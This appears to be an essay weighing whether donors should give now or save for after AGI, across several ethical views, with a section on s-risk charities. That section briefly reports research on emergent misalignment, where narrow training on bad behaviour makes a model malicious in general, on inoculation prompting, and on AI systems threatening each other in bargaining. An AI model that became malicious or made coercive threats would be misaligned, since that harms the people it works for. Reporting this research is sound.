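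The largest AI-linked fortunes have so far paid out very little. According to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held assets worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of those assets. But it had started the year with only about $14 million, and it received its current stake in OpenAI through a restructuring that was completed only in October.

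The OpenAI Foundation is now making grants faster. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), puts its approved grants at $1 billion over the eight months to December 2026, of which it has paid out several hundred million. At this rate it would approve about 0.9% of its end-2025 assets each year, or roughly 3% between August 2026 and the end of 2029. That is closer to MacAskill's 5% than to Manifund's 30 to 50%, but the foundation doesn't necessarily agree with him. It may be spending slowly because nearly all of its wealth is in a company that has postponed its stock-market listing, and because it is still hiring staff.

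Anthropic's money may come sooner. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and many employees will be able to sell or donate most of theirs next spring. The founders' promise isn't legally binding, according to listing documents cited in Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), and none of that money has gone to charity yet. The company will also put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains that this fund will be a limited liability company, which, unlike a private foundation, doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year. Anthropic could therefore follow MacAskill's plan without breaking any payout rule. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or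 political giving, so the fund won't spend money on the elections that Manifund has in mind.

Even donors who want to spend quickly would need years to do so at the pace of today's biggest givers. The Gates Foundation paid out nearly $8.5 billion in 2025. At that rate, the founders' $112 billion would last 13 years, even without investment returns. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

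*Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, down from $474 million the year before. The 2025 total was about 2.5% of its $16 billion, and more than three-quarters of it went to other nonprofits that Musk had founded. By contrast, Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Tuna and Moskovitz founded, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it might grow a lot, partly because Coefficient Giving wants to spend faster as more money arrives. Under Manifund's argument, a donor who already has cash should respond this way, although much of this money will go to global health.

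If Anthropic's employees start giving in large amounts next spring, donors to the causes those employees favor have only a few months left before money for those causes becomes less scarce. New donors may take longer than that to choose what to fund, and charities will need time to hire, while a donor with $1 million can make her grant this week.

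## How much saving is worth under different ethical views

Two donors can agree about when AGI will arrive, what will happen to property and how fast savings will grow, and still have good reasons to use $1 million differently. One may care about how the whole future turns out, while the other cares about people who are ill this year. We can see how much the choice depends on values by keeping the factual estimates fixed and changing only what counts as good.

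### One million dollars as a share of the world

The estimate comes from a commenter on L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Another reader had pointed out that people spend only billions of dollars on influencing AGI but are keeping something like $100 trillion for the time after it. If they spend $10 billion on influencing AGI, a donor's $1 million is a share of that spending 10,000 times as large as its share of the $100 trillion. The commenter thought this comparison exaggerated the case for giving now.

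The world's wealth is about $500 trillion, so $1 million is 2 billionths of it. A good investor might increase her share before AGI arrives, but somebody might also confiscate her savings, and the commenter assumes these roughly cancel out. Few other wealth owners will share an altruistic donor's aims, so the commenter guesses that her influence over what she cares about could be ten times her share of wealth, or 20 billionths.

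Suppose that donors will give $10 billion to AI safety before lock-in, and that another $10 billion would reduce existential risk by one percentage point. The donor's $1 million is a ten-thousandth of the extra $10 billion, so it would reduce the risk by one in a million, which is 50 times 2 in 100 million. The commenter concluded that giving now is about 100 times better, apparently by comparing one in a million with a rounded figure of 1 in 100 million.

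The first step assumes that the donor's investments grow as fast as everyone else's. According to Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, L Rudolf L expects this after AGI because everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers, so all existing fortunes will grow at the same rate. The donor could then increase her share of the world's wealth only by investing better than other owners before that point or by spending less than they do afterwards. Even if she made MacAskill's tenfold return on AI stocks, her share would grow only fivefold if the world's wealth doubled in the meantime, and giving now would still be 10 times better.

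The tenfold increase in influence depends on what other people want. The commenter notes that less than 3% of income today goes to broadly altruistic purposes, and hardly any of that reflects impartial concern for the long-run future. If the owners of 3% of the world's wealth want resources in distant parts of space and everyone else is content with Earth, the donor's share of the distant resources would be 33 times her share of wealth. But if AI systems or governments have their own plans for those resources, she may get no multiplier, in which case giving now would be 500 times better than saving.

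The one percentage point is the least certain number, and the commenter gives no evidence for it. Saving would break even if $10 billion reduced existential risk by only 0.02 points, a fiftieth of that estimate. In the discussion under *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard describes a forecasting exercise in which a small change to the question changed people's answers by a factor of 750,000. Bouchard prefers to stop, or at least slow down, when an argument depends on a number that nobody can justify. A donor can't stop, because keeping the money is also a choice, but she shouldn't put much trust in a factor of 50. The commenter could imagine reasonable people using other inputs and reaching the opposite answer.

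### When twice the resources do twice the good

The calculation best fits resource-linear values, under which twice the resources produce about twice the good, without limit. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible has such values. For that person, even 2 billionths of the world's wealth does about 2 billionths as much good as all of it.

In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano observes that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had a small or unpredictable effect on today's world. He thinks there is a good chance that AI will change this, so that the distribution of wealth shortly after human-level AI arrives has very long-lasting consequences. If he is right, savings held at that time could matter far more than a medieval fortune matters now.

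These shares could be worth many lives because the future may be very large. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives a figure of 10^14 future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. If humanity settles the Milky Way, the figure is 10^36 without digital minds and higher with them. With 10^14 future lives, reducing extinction risk by one in a million is worth 100 million lives in expectation, and a share of 2 in 100 million of the resources would support 2 million lives. The same $1 million would save about 250 lives through bednets, at the paper's figure of $4,000 per life.

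A donor who accepts these numbers should prefer either option to bednets. The size of the future doesn't help her choose between the two, because a larger future multiplies the value of both by the same amount, so the ratio between them is 50 to 1 whether there are 10^14 lives to come or 10^36.

Trade could make saving more attractive to people with resource-linear values, since they would need some wealth to offer. A donor who cares equally about all parts of the universe could sell her claims on Earth to people who care mainly about Earth, in return for a larger amount of distant resources. Both sides would gain because each would give up what it values less. The commenter mentions this kind of deal as one reason for the tenfold multiplier. The deal would work only if distant resources had owners who could sell them and somebody enforced the contracts, and it would work less well if many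 others were trying to buy the same resources.

Another participant in the thread suggests that money looks useful for satisfying preferences that always benefit from more resources and that the people in power won't share. If a saver's aims would appeal to most decent people, others may pay for them, and her own savings matter much less. A utilitarian's savings also matter much less if the people who end up with power are utilitarians, because they will use her share about as well as she would.

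### When most surviving futures fall short

The commenter's calculation treats a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival as equal to a millionth of the future's resources. Whether this is reasonable depends on how good the future would be without her savings. Let V be the value of a surviving future on a scale where 1 means that all resources go to the best uses by her standards. Let p be the chance of survival, d the increase in that chance from her gift, and k her share of influence if she saves. Then

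**gain from giving = d × V**

**gain from saving = p × k × (1 − V)**

The value of saving is multiplied by 1 − V because her share would have done some good if someone else had held it. If p is 80%, d is one in a million and k is 2 in 100 million, the comparison is as follows.

| V, the value of a surviving future | Good done by giving now, compared with saving |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 250 times as much |
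| 0.44 | 50 times as much |
| 0.1 | 7 times as much |
| 0.044 | 2.9 times as much |
| 0.01 | 0.6 times as much |

The commenter's inputs give 50 to 1 only if V is about 0.44. Will's estimate for full automation of AI research in 2027, from Forethought's note on leverage, is 0.044. If V is 0.044, giving to reduce extinction risk loses most of its advantage over saving, and if V is below about 0.016, saving is better.

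This is the main reason an upside-focused donor might save even if she expects AGI soon. If, like MacAskill, she expects most futures in which humanity survives to fall far short of the best, she has more reason to want her own share of resources, because hardly anyone else would use them well.

But the table compares saving only with work on survival. A donor who thinks V is 0.044 should also look for direct work that raises V, such as preventing a small group from seizing power. Suppose that $10 billion of such work would raise V by 0.01. Her $1 million would then raise V by one in a million. Given the 80% chance of survival, the expected gain is 0.8 in a million, about 50 times what she would gain by saving. A low V therefore favors saving only if spending before AGI can't do much to raise V.

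The formula also assumes that she can make her own small part of the future excellent, whatever happens elsewhere. That suits someone who values happy lives wherever they are, but not someone who thinks a good future needs fair institutions or rights for everyone, because these can't be bought in shares of a fifty-millionth. A downside-focused donor can't use this scale either, because she may count some futures in which humanity survives as worse than extinction.

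### Values that a small sum can satisfy

A modest amount of resources can largely satisfy some values. These probably include much of what people want for themselves, at least in a world rich enough to treat every disease. A commenter on L Rudolf L's essay says there isn't much anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one.

Suppose that savings of w satisfy a share w / (w + c) of a person's wants, where c is $10,000 at post-AGI prices. Savings of $100,000 would then satisfy 91% of her wants, $1 million would satisfy 99%, and $2 million would satisfy 99.5%. The second million adds half a percentage point, but it could have paid for several researchers before AGI.

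Someone with such values might keep a small reserve and spend the rest. The reserve would be most useful if AGI made human work worthless and governments did little to help. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* gives the example of a family that puts off a trip to Italy to save money. If AGI goes well, the family will be so much richer by 2040 that the money will add far less to their lives than the trip would today, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. The paper advises that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar now than to keep it until after 2050.

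One commenter there argues that having $300,000 invested at the start of an AI takeoff instead of $100,000 wouldn't measurably change the share of the world's resources an ordinary family ends up controlling. For someone who wants security, this is a good argument against saving. It doesn't work for someone with resource-linear values, under which a share three times as large is three times as good, even if both are tiny.

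Some selfish wants may be insatiable. A commenter on L Rudolf L's essay says that doubling his wealth would matter if it could double his lifespan. Another expects people to be able to buy intelligence and energy after AGI, and imagines a billionaire giving up everything for a modest increase in either. Status is another example, since staying richer than one's neighbours requires more money whenever they get richer. People with these wants could rationally save as much as possible, provided that extra years of life are sold rather than allocated by a government.

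Moral aims can also be satiable. Someone may want nobody to go hungry, or a particular forest to survive. After AGI, achieving such aims could cost a tiny fraction of the world's income, so a single willing rich person or government could pay for them. A donor with these aims therefore has more reason to try to make those in power care about them than to build up a fortune. She can still do this now by trying to persuade AI companies to build such concerns into their systems. If she fails, a small fund might preserve the forest, but only if the people who then own everything else leave the forest alone.

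### People who need help today

Much charitable giving goes to people who are poor or ill now. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025) is by ScienceMon, a biologist in his or her thirties who has pledged to donate but feels unable to contribute to AI safety. If superintelligence arrives soon and goes very badly, ScienceMon won't be alive to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes very well, nobody will need much help by then. Either outcome is a reason to give to global health now.

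Caleb Maresca replied that there are outcomes in between. AI could make capital more valuable while putting billions of people without savings out of work. They would need help, and a donor who had saved would have more to give. L Rudolf L's essay offers a reason to expect this in poor countries. Even if rich countries pay all their citizens a basic income, present political systems would make it hard to extend it to foreigners. Countries would also have less reason to accept immigrants once they no longer needed human workers, so the poorest people might stay poor even in a very rich world.

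Suppose a donor weighing these cases thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone dies or her money is lost, a 50% chance that poverty ends without her help, and a 20% chance that poor people still need it. S × H is then 0.2 times the good a dollar does in the last case, relative to today. If her money doubles, and cheaper medicine lets each dollar do twice as much good in that case, the product is 2 × 0.2 × 2, or 0.8. Because this is less than 1, she should give now, but a somewhat higher return or a greater chance of lasting poverty would make saving better.

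In a column carried by the Taipei Times, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that AI might make it cheaper to help later. He imagines a problem that costs $10 billion to fix today but, because of AI, only $5 billion in ten years. At a 5% return, $10 billion would grow to $16.3 billion by then, enough to fix the problem more than three times over. He concludes that donors should give reversible problems lower priority and concentrate on harm that nobody can undo later, such as lead poisoning and malnutrition in children. If people are going to live longer and better lives, protecting a child from permanent brain damage becomes more valuable.

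The distinction between reversible and irreversible harm is useful but easy to apply too widely. A cure for depression in 2036 could help someone who is depressed today, but it couldn't give back the ten years she had lost. Waiting for cheaper solutions makes most sense when the harm in the meantime is small, or when the same money can prevent much more harm later. If AI makes a solution very cheap, other people may pay for it before the saver does.

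Bouchard's second argument against patient philanthropy reaches a similar conclusion without relying on AI. At GiveWell's estimates of $3,000 to $5,500 per life, $10 billion would save at least 1,818,000 lives now. If the donor invested it for a century at 7%, she would have $8.68 trillion. But by then poor countries might be as rich as the United States is today, and saving a life in them might cost $7.5 million, as it now does in the United States. In that case she would save 1,157,000 lives, or 36% fewer. In the G × S × H test, G is 868 and H is one in 1,364, so the product is 0.64 before counting any risk to the money.

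The result assumes that today's poorest countries catch up. A commenter replied that the case for waiting requires only that one large region remain poor, and that under simple assumptions waiting is better than giving now if investments grow faster than the incomes of the people the donor wants to help. Trammell, also in the comments, says his own argument implies only that giving will probably be better at some later date, so long as recipients discount the future or care too little about their descendants. It doesn't imply that waiting a century is better than giving now.

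Neither side's case depends much on what happens in the next three years. Bouchard's figures imply that the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year, so money invested at 7% a year for three years would save only about 1% fewer lives than money donated now. If AGI might arrive within that time, the chance that it ends poverty or kills the donor matters far more than catch-up growth.

Animals are the clearest exception among near-term causes. Maresca pointed out that AGI could go well for people without going well for animals, in which case a donor who saved would have more to spend on them. Cheap meat substitutes might end factory farming, but better technology could also make factory farming more profitable. A donor can't assume that a richer society would solve the problem, and if few others cared, money for animals might still be scarce. This is a reason to save only if the donor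 cares about future animals. Farmed chickens live for weeks, so a donor who counts only the animals alive today has to help them now.

Other commenters on ScienceMon's post doubted that savings would be useful after AGI. Tristan Cook thought that human extinction or loss of control was the most likely outcome, and that even in good outcomes the economy might be very different from today's. Jackson Wagner thought donors should use their money while the future was still easy to change. He added that someone almost certain that AI would kill everyone might find near-term charities attractive again, since there would be hardly any long-run future to improve. Such a donor would then give to the same charities as ScienceMon, but for a different reason.

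### People who could live for a thousand years

Person-affecting views count benefits to people who exist anyway and give no weight to creating new people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows that the stakes can be very high even for people alive today, although these views are sometimes thought to make extinction much less important because most of the lives it would prevent would be those of future people.

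He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence brought treatments for ageing and kept everybody's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence would increase their life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40. If the treatments added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

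These figures show that each person has much to gain from making AI safe, but they compare launching superintelligence with never launching it, so they don't establish when a donor should spend. With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 existing lives in expectation. That is 32 times as many as $1 million would save through bednets at $4,000 per life. Bednets would save more lives if $10 billion of AI safety work reduced the risk by less than about 0.03 percentage points.

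The same reasoning raises the value of bednets. A child who survives malaria in 2027 may live long enough to benefit from the new medicine. If that gives her a 50% chance of gaining 1,400 years, saving her adds about 700 years of life in expectation, instead of perhaps 60. A later donation can't help a child who has already died. This is Cowen's argument about irreversible harm, with a much larger gain in life expectancy.

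Waiting also reduces the number of people a donor with person-affecting values can help. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die each day. That is roughly 190 million people over three years, nearly all of whom are alive now. A total utilitarian could spend the saved money on other people, but that wouldn't make up for the loss on a view that counts only people who already exist.

Saving could still be right if rich countries kept the new treatments to themselves. If a treatment cost $10,000 and added more than a thousand years to a life, a donor whose $1 million had tripled could pay for 300 people to have it. That is close to the number of people her original $1 million would save today if spent on bednets, and she might be able to pay for the treatments before the price fell. Wagner suggests lobbying for medical breakthroughs to reach poor countries quickly, which could help far more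 people than buying individual treatments. Such campaigns may need to start before the treatments exist.

Someone who counts each year of life 3% less than the one before would value Bostrom's 1,400 years at about 33 present years and the ordinary 40 at about 18, if mortality stays constant in both cases. Discounting therefore makes the long life worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, rather than 35 times as much. An impatient donor with person-affecting values has less reason to prefer AI safety to other ways of saving lives, and even less reason to invest for a distant date.

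### Saving while learning what matters

Many donors don't know which of these views is right. Saving lets them keep thinking before they make a grant they can't take back. But waiting helps only if they learn something while the money can still make a difference.

Suppose a donor considers two moral views equally likely. Under each view, a different project is worth 10 and the other is worth nothing. If she chooses a project today, the expected value is 5. If she waits three years and has a chance L of discovering which view is right, the expected value rises to 5 × (1 + L), before allowing for growth and the risk of loss. With a 5% annual return and a 13% yearly risk of loss, the combined factor for growth and survival (G × S) is 0.76 over three years, so waiting is better only if L is above 31%.

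Philosophers have argued about population ethics for decades without agreeing. AI systems might speed up progress, but if they can settle such questions only once AGI arrives, the donor may get her answer after lock-in. She may also be persuaded by a bad argument and think she has learned something, since systems that can find better moral arguments may also be good at making bad ones convincing.

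Waiting is a more promising way to answer practical questions. Wagner expects the transition to AGI to make clearer which causes are important and which efforts can succeed, but he also expects more competition by then because everyone else will have noticed AGI. For example, a donor who already knows that she wants to protect animals might learn a great deal by waiting until AI companies decide how their systems should treat animals, but she would then be too late to influence that decision.

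A donor can also fund direct work that preserves other people's chance to learn. Preventing a small group from locking in its values leaves later generations room to correct moral mistakes, including the donor's. This work is valuable on many ethical views, and it may do more than saving to protect her own chance to learn.

If she remains unsure which view is right, her decision also depends on how she combines them. She could divide her money according to her confidence in each. If she were 10% confident in a view that favored saving, she would keep $100,000 of her $1 million. If she instead added up the expected good across all views, the view with the largest numbers would usually determine her choice. Even a small credence in resource-linear values would outweigh everything else, because the future might contain 10^14 lives or more. But on the commenter's figures, those values also favor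 giving to AI safety now over saving.

### Who loses when the time is short

If AGI is only two years away, ordinary investment returns add little, so any large benefit from saving has to come from an AI boom or from what the money can do after AGI. A donor who saves until then also gives up the chance to affect whether the transition goes well, which matters on almost every ethical view.

Suppose that a hundred donors with different values each have $1 million. If they all save, each has some private influence after AGI, but none gains influence relative to the others, and the risk remains the same. By the commenter's figures, if they all pay for AI safety, they reduce the risk by about one in 10,000. Everyone who values survival benefits from the whole reduction, whatever else they want from the future. Each donor would prefer the others to pay, but at a ratio of 50 to 1, paying is worthwhile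 even if the others don't.

Many value systems lose from saving when time is short. By saving, someone with satiable values gives up a better chance of a world in which a small sum would be enough. Someone who wants to end poverty may save for a time when it has already ended, or when nobody is alive to help. People who value political equality have another reason not to save for very long periods. Bouchard expects foundations that grow without limit to promote oligarchy unless governments ban them, although $1 million kept for three years would hardly have that effect.

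Saving remains attractive to people who value resources linearly, think a typical future in which humanity survives is nearly worthless, and think little can be done to improve it. It also suits people whose cause may stay neglected after AGI, such as some animal advocates, and people with personal wants that more money will keep satisfying better even when they are very rich. People who think extra money can hardly affect AI risk also have less to lose by waiting. In each case, saving makes sense only if the money keeps its purchasing power after AGI, so anyone who doubts that it will should give now.

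| Ethical view | G: growth | S: survival of the money | H: good done per dollar later | Usual choice with short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource-linear, surviving futures fairly good | Only growth beyond that of the world's wealth counts | People and property rights must both survive | Low, though trade could raise it | Give now |
| Resource-linear, surviving futures mostly poor | Only growth beyond that of the world's wealth counts | People and property rights must both survive | Higher, because few others would use the money well | Give to improve the future, or save if nothing can improve it |
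| Satiable | Matters little beyond a modest sum | A small reserve is enough | Close to zero beyond that reserve | Keep a small reserve and spend the rest |
| Helping poor people soon | Has to exceed the rise in the cost of helping | Low if AGI is likely to end in disaster | Near zero if poverty ends, high if poor countries are left out | Give now, first to prevent irreversible harm |
| Helping animals soon | High returns are useful if farming continues | Owners must still be free to fund the cause | Could stay high if few others care | Give for animals alive now, perhaps save for later ones |
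| Person-affecting | Can't help people who die during the wait | The donor's money must outlast the transition | High only if people lack access to new treatments | Give now |
| Uncertain between views | Adds to the value of learning | Has to last until she learns something | Higher after learning, near zero after lock-in | Give most of it now and perhaps keep a reserve |

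## Suffering-focused views: saving against work on s-risks

A donor with a downside-focused view prioritizes preventing very bad outcomes, above all suffering, over creating very good ones. She thinks her $1 million should go towards making the worst futures less likely, even if she agrees that a galaxy full of happy people would be wonderful. If those worst futures are centuries away, she seems to have more reason than most donors to save.

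### What makes a view downside-focused

Lukas Gloor, who has written about how people with suffering-focused views should set priorities, classifies ethical views as upside-focused or downside-focused by what they recommend in practice, so the label depends partly on facts. A classical utilitarian gives happiness and suffering equal weight but is usually upside-focused, because the long-run future seems to offer far more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. If she learned that the future would almost certainly be terrible, the same values would make her downside-focused.

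Gloor's rough guess is that a view is clearly downside-focused if it gives preventing extreme suffering 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as much weight as creating the best possible happiness. These ratios are very loose because nobody has a common unit for suffering and happiness. Many people don't need a ratio, because they see little value in adding happy people to the world.

One reader objected that the category of suffering-focused views lumps together people who want different things. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering might prefer an empty universe, while someone who gives suffering only a little extra weight would want humanity to survive. Gloor replied that views tend to form two clusters once people ask which long-term projects to fund. That grouping is good enough for a donor choosing between grants, but people with suffering-focused views still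 disagree about extinction.

### Why AI matters more than extinction on these views

Downside-focused donors spend little effort on creating a utopia because making astronomically bad futures less likely can prevent far more suffering in expectation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world stays roughly as it is, with factory farms, disease and wild animals that die young, and a 10% chance that civilisation spreads through space and causes suffering on an astronomical scale. If the second future contains a million times as much suffering as the first, making it one percentage point less likely prevents 100,000 times as much expected suffering as turning every future of the first kind into a paradise. The factor of a million is only an illustration.

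She also has no general reason to fund work against extinction, because if humanity died out, nobody from Earth would spread suffering through space. Gloor thinks it 80 to 90% likely that even a very large pandemic or nuclear war would only delay space settlement. The survivors might rebuild with worse values or more hostile politics, so preventing such a catastrophe has benefits on downside-focused views too. He tentatively thinks these benefits don't outweigh the greater chance of spreading suffering that comes with prevention. But he rejects any attempt to make extinction more likely, because other people care deeply about survival and cooperating with them offers better ways to reduce suffering.

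AI is different because a misaligned system wouldn't leave space empty. It might create huge numbers of minds that were useful to it but could suffer, or run detailed simulations containing sentient beings. An AI that cared about suffering would accept slightly less efficient machines to avoid this. Gloor therefore expects successful alignment to prevent much of the suffering that AI could cause.

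Partial success at alignment could be worse than failure, however. An AI that aims to create as many happy minds as possible might create vast numbers of minds in conditions that make them miserable. An AI with human values might also face a rival that threatens to do whatever humans hate most. Gloor considers alignment work roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused donors if researchers ignore such near misses, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. He particularly favors AI systems that people can still correct, and policies that prevent a race between developers.

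He expected most AI safety work to suit both kinds of donor, at least as long as researchers didn't feel strong pressure from short timelines, but many of them now do. A downside-focused donor therefore can't assume that the new money from AI companies' employees will fund the work she wants, even if nearly all of it goes to AI safety. This makes her own dollar more valuable, both now and later, than it would be if she could count on theirs.

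### The premises behind a focus on s-risks

A donor with a downside-focused view could still give everything to hospices. Tobias Baumann's *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (2020) explains what else she would have to believe to prioritize s-risks, and discusses the objections.

The donor would have to be a longtermist. Baumann argues for longtermism on the grounds that future beings matter as much as present ones and will probably vastly outnumber them. Critics reply that nobody can predictably help future beings. They say that later decisions may undo today's work, that later people may be better placed to solve their own problems, and that each person has little influence if a vast number of people shape the outcome. Baumann answers that a donor who is badly placed to shape the future can invest her money and wait for better opportunities.

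Short timelines weaken both the objection and his answer to it. If AGI leads to lock-in, nobody can later undo what people achieve beforehand or correct what goes wrong. But the better opportunities the investor is waiting for may never come.

She would also have to prioritize reducing suffering over other long-term aims, which depends on both values and facts. Optimists point out that technology should make it easier for people to get what they want without hurting anyone, and that few people wish to cause suffering for its own sake. Pessimists point to the rapid growth of factory farming and fear that people will treat artificial minds the way they treat farmed animals. Even someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight could choose to work on s-risks if her forecast were pessimistic enough.

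Finally, she would have to believe that the best way to reduce expected suffering is to prevent the worst outcomes. One reason to believe this is that today's suffering is very small compared with the suffering possible in a civilisation spread over many planets. Critics worry that such reasoning lets a tiny probability of a huge disaster determine every choice. The worst outcomes may also be harder to prevent than smaller ones, and much of the expected suffering may lie in futures that are only moderately bad.

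Baumann accepts moderate versions of all three beliefs. He thinks further work on s-risks is valuable, but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work. Someone who agrees with him shouldn't treat astronomical numbers as a reason to accept a saving plan no matter how unlikely it is to succeed.

### What s-risk work consists of

The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025), a small non-profit that Baumann co-founded, worries about authoritarian regimes that use surveillance to stay in power for generations, and about cruel people with powerful technology. It also worries about the exploitation of artificial minds, conflict between AI systems, and the spread of factory farming or wild-animal suffering into space. Work on these dangers might mean keeping malevolent people out of power, setting standards for experiments on minds that could suffer, or designing AI systems that can settle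 disputes safely.

Two AI systems might each threaten something terrible to make the other give way, and if neither gives way, one may carry out its threat. A "safe Pareto improvement" is a change to how both sides bargain that leaves neither worse off, however the bargaining goes. For example, they could agree in advance to replace the destructive penalty for a failed negotiation with a harmless one, without changing who gives way.

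The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Tristan Cook is now managing director, is drafting policies that would make AI companies' systems more likely to bargain in this way. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) says the center planned to turn these policies into concrete requests during 2026. The center also studies how AI systems acquire malicious personalities. It helped write the original paper on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can become malicious in general.

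The center then led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers tell the model to behave badly during training, so that it learns to treat the bad behaviour as a response to that instruction and behaves better without it. Anthropic found this effective in concurrent and later work. A handful of researchers can therefore do work that a leading AI company finds useful. But Anthropic did some of its work at the same time, so the method might have appeared almost as soon without the center.

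### Baumann's case for patience

Baumann's *Thoughts on patient philanthropy* (2020) argues that saving suits people with suffering-focused views especially well. People can usually do more about a danger in the years or decades before it appears than much further ahead. Serious s-risks require very advanced technology, so Baumann thought they were probably a long way off. Someone worried about extinction might face the danger sooner and have more reason to spend. The most influential time to give can therefore differ between donors, even if they agree on every forecast.

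He also saw few urgent projects that would directly reduce s-risks. Researchers had struggled to find any that were clearly very effective, and he expected more to appear as the dangers came closer and people understood them better. He thought shares were attractive even after allowing for risk. A donor with fairly mild risk aversion who borrowed to double her investment could treat an expected return of 10.5% a year as equivalent to a guaranteed 6.1%.

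He didn't recommend putting everything in shares, however. He favored both financial and non-financial investment, such as building a movement and researching which projects to fund.

Baumann thought the best argument for spending sooner was that s-risk work received so little money. If the field grew, it might never be as neglected again, and each later dollar would do less good. He also worried that savings would disappear when donors needed them most. A world war would lower share prices, and governments might take private wealth through taxes, inflation or forced loans, as they did in the world wars. During a long peace, shares might do well, but charities might also have plenty of money and less suffering to prevent.

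He left open what would happen if AI made the economy grow very fast, since returns and hingeyness might both be high. But he wrote that if transformative AI came soon, people who wanted to reduce s-risks would have a unique opportunity to act, and investing arguably wouldn't make much sense. His case for patience was therefore conditional, and a donor who now expects AGI in 2028 can accept his reasoning and still spend her money now.

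Others in the field already took near-term AI seriously. In *Donation Recommendations 2018*, the Effective Altruism Foundation, which then ran the Center on Long-Term Risk, cited a significant chance that AI would transform civilisation in the near future.

### When the decision comes long before the suffering

Short timelines may change when people need to act to prevent a danger, but they don't refute the rule that people should act in the years before it appears. Suppose people fix an AI system's goals in 2029, and those goals lead to enormous suffering from 2500 onwards. A donor who saves until 2450 would be acting fifty years before the suffering starts, but about four centuries after the decision that causes it.

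Even if s-risks lie far ahead, the donor needs to know how much of the outcome can still be changed after AGI. If lock-in is gradual, or if the greatest danger comes from a conflict that nobody can foresee until much later, money may keep some influence for decades. In that case, Baumann's argument would still apply to part of her capital.

Brian Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, likewise treats AGI as a possible deadline. In his example, wealth grows from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46 units before levelling off at 50, and he thinks the same idea applies to building a movement. If a movement grew this way and AGI arrived in the fourth year, starting a year earlier would double the movement's size from 7 to 14 units, but if AGI arrived in the twelfth year, the movement would have 50 units either way. Starting early therefore matters most if AGI arrives while the movement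 is still growing quickly.

Tomasik adds that if AGI never comes, much less suffering is at stake, so activists can ignore that possibility. This is a reason to plan for AGI, but it doesn't favor planning for an early date over a late one. If AGI came in 2045, just as much suffering might be at stake, and a donor who had spent everything by 2028 would have nothing left to spend in the 17 years before it.

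Tomasik also doubts that acting early is as valuable as a movement's growth rate suggests. If a movement grew by 50% a year and the impact of early work grew at the same rate, an activist in 1975 would have achieved as much as 58 activists in 1985 and almost 200,000 in 2005. He finds that hard to believe, because movements run out of people to recruit and often shrink. He also considers a lower rate, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. Soares said he would very likely prefer $10 million immediately to $20 million in five years, which implies a discount of about 15% a year. Tomasik thinks that may be sensible for one organisation but not for altruism as a whole, since new opportunities appear as old ones fade. This argument would fail under lock-in, because no later cause could replace a missed chance to shape AI.

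### A field that can't yet absorb much money

If good projects are still scarce, a donor can fund research that might find better ones, rather than back bad projects or buy shares. Baumann would count this as investing. If each researcher could train an equally capable newcomer in two years, the number of researchers could grow by about 41% a year, far faster than a share index, until the field ran out of suitable people.

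In practice, opportunities to spend more on s-risk work might run out quickly, because more money can't immediately produce more mentors. In 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk was in contact with more than 150 people who might contribute to its work, and thought perhaps five to ten of them could turn out to be really valuable. In 2025 it received a record number of applications for its summer fellowship but took only four fellows, because it wanted to keep the standard of hiring and mentoring high.

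Some useful work doesn't require new recruits. Forethought thinks detailed plans that rely on existing techniques are most valuable under short timelines. For s-risks, such plans could include the center's proposals to AI companies, provided someone finishes them in time and the companies act on them.

The field's budgets are tiny by the standards of AI philanthropy. For 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk wanted to raise $400,000 to help it hire up to three researchers for experiments with AI models, another for research on when to intervene, and a community coordinator, while keeping 12 months of reserves. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) usually spent about $125,000 a year. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a goal of $200,000. Half of that would retain CRS's key staff, and the full amount could pay for the equivalent of three full-time team members.

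A donor with $1 million could have met both goals and had $400,000 left. If she had given that away, much of it might have sat in a charity's bank account. The Center for Reducing Suffering told donors that it could use more than it was asking for, but might not spend the extra money until later. Giving a charity more than it can soon spend is also a way of saving, except that the charity decides when to spend the money and the donor can't move it to another group if she changes her mind.

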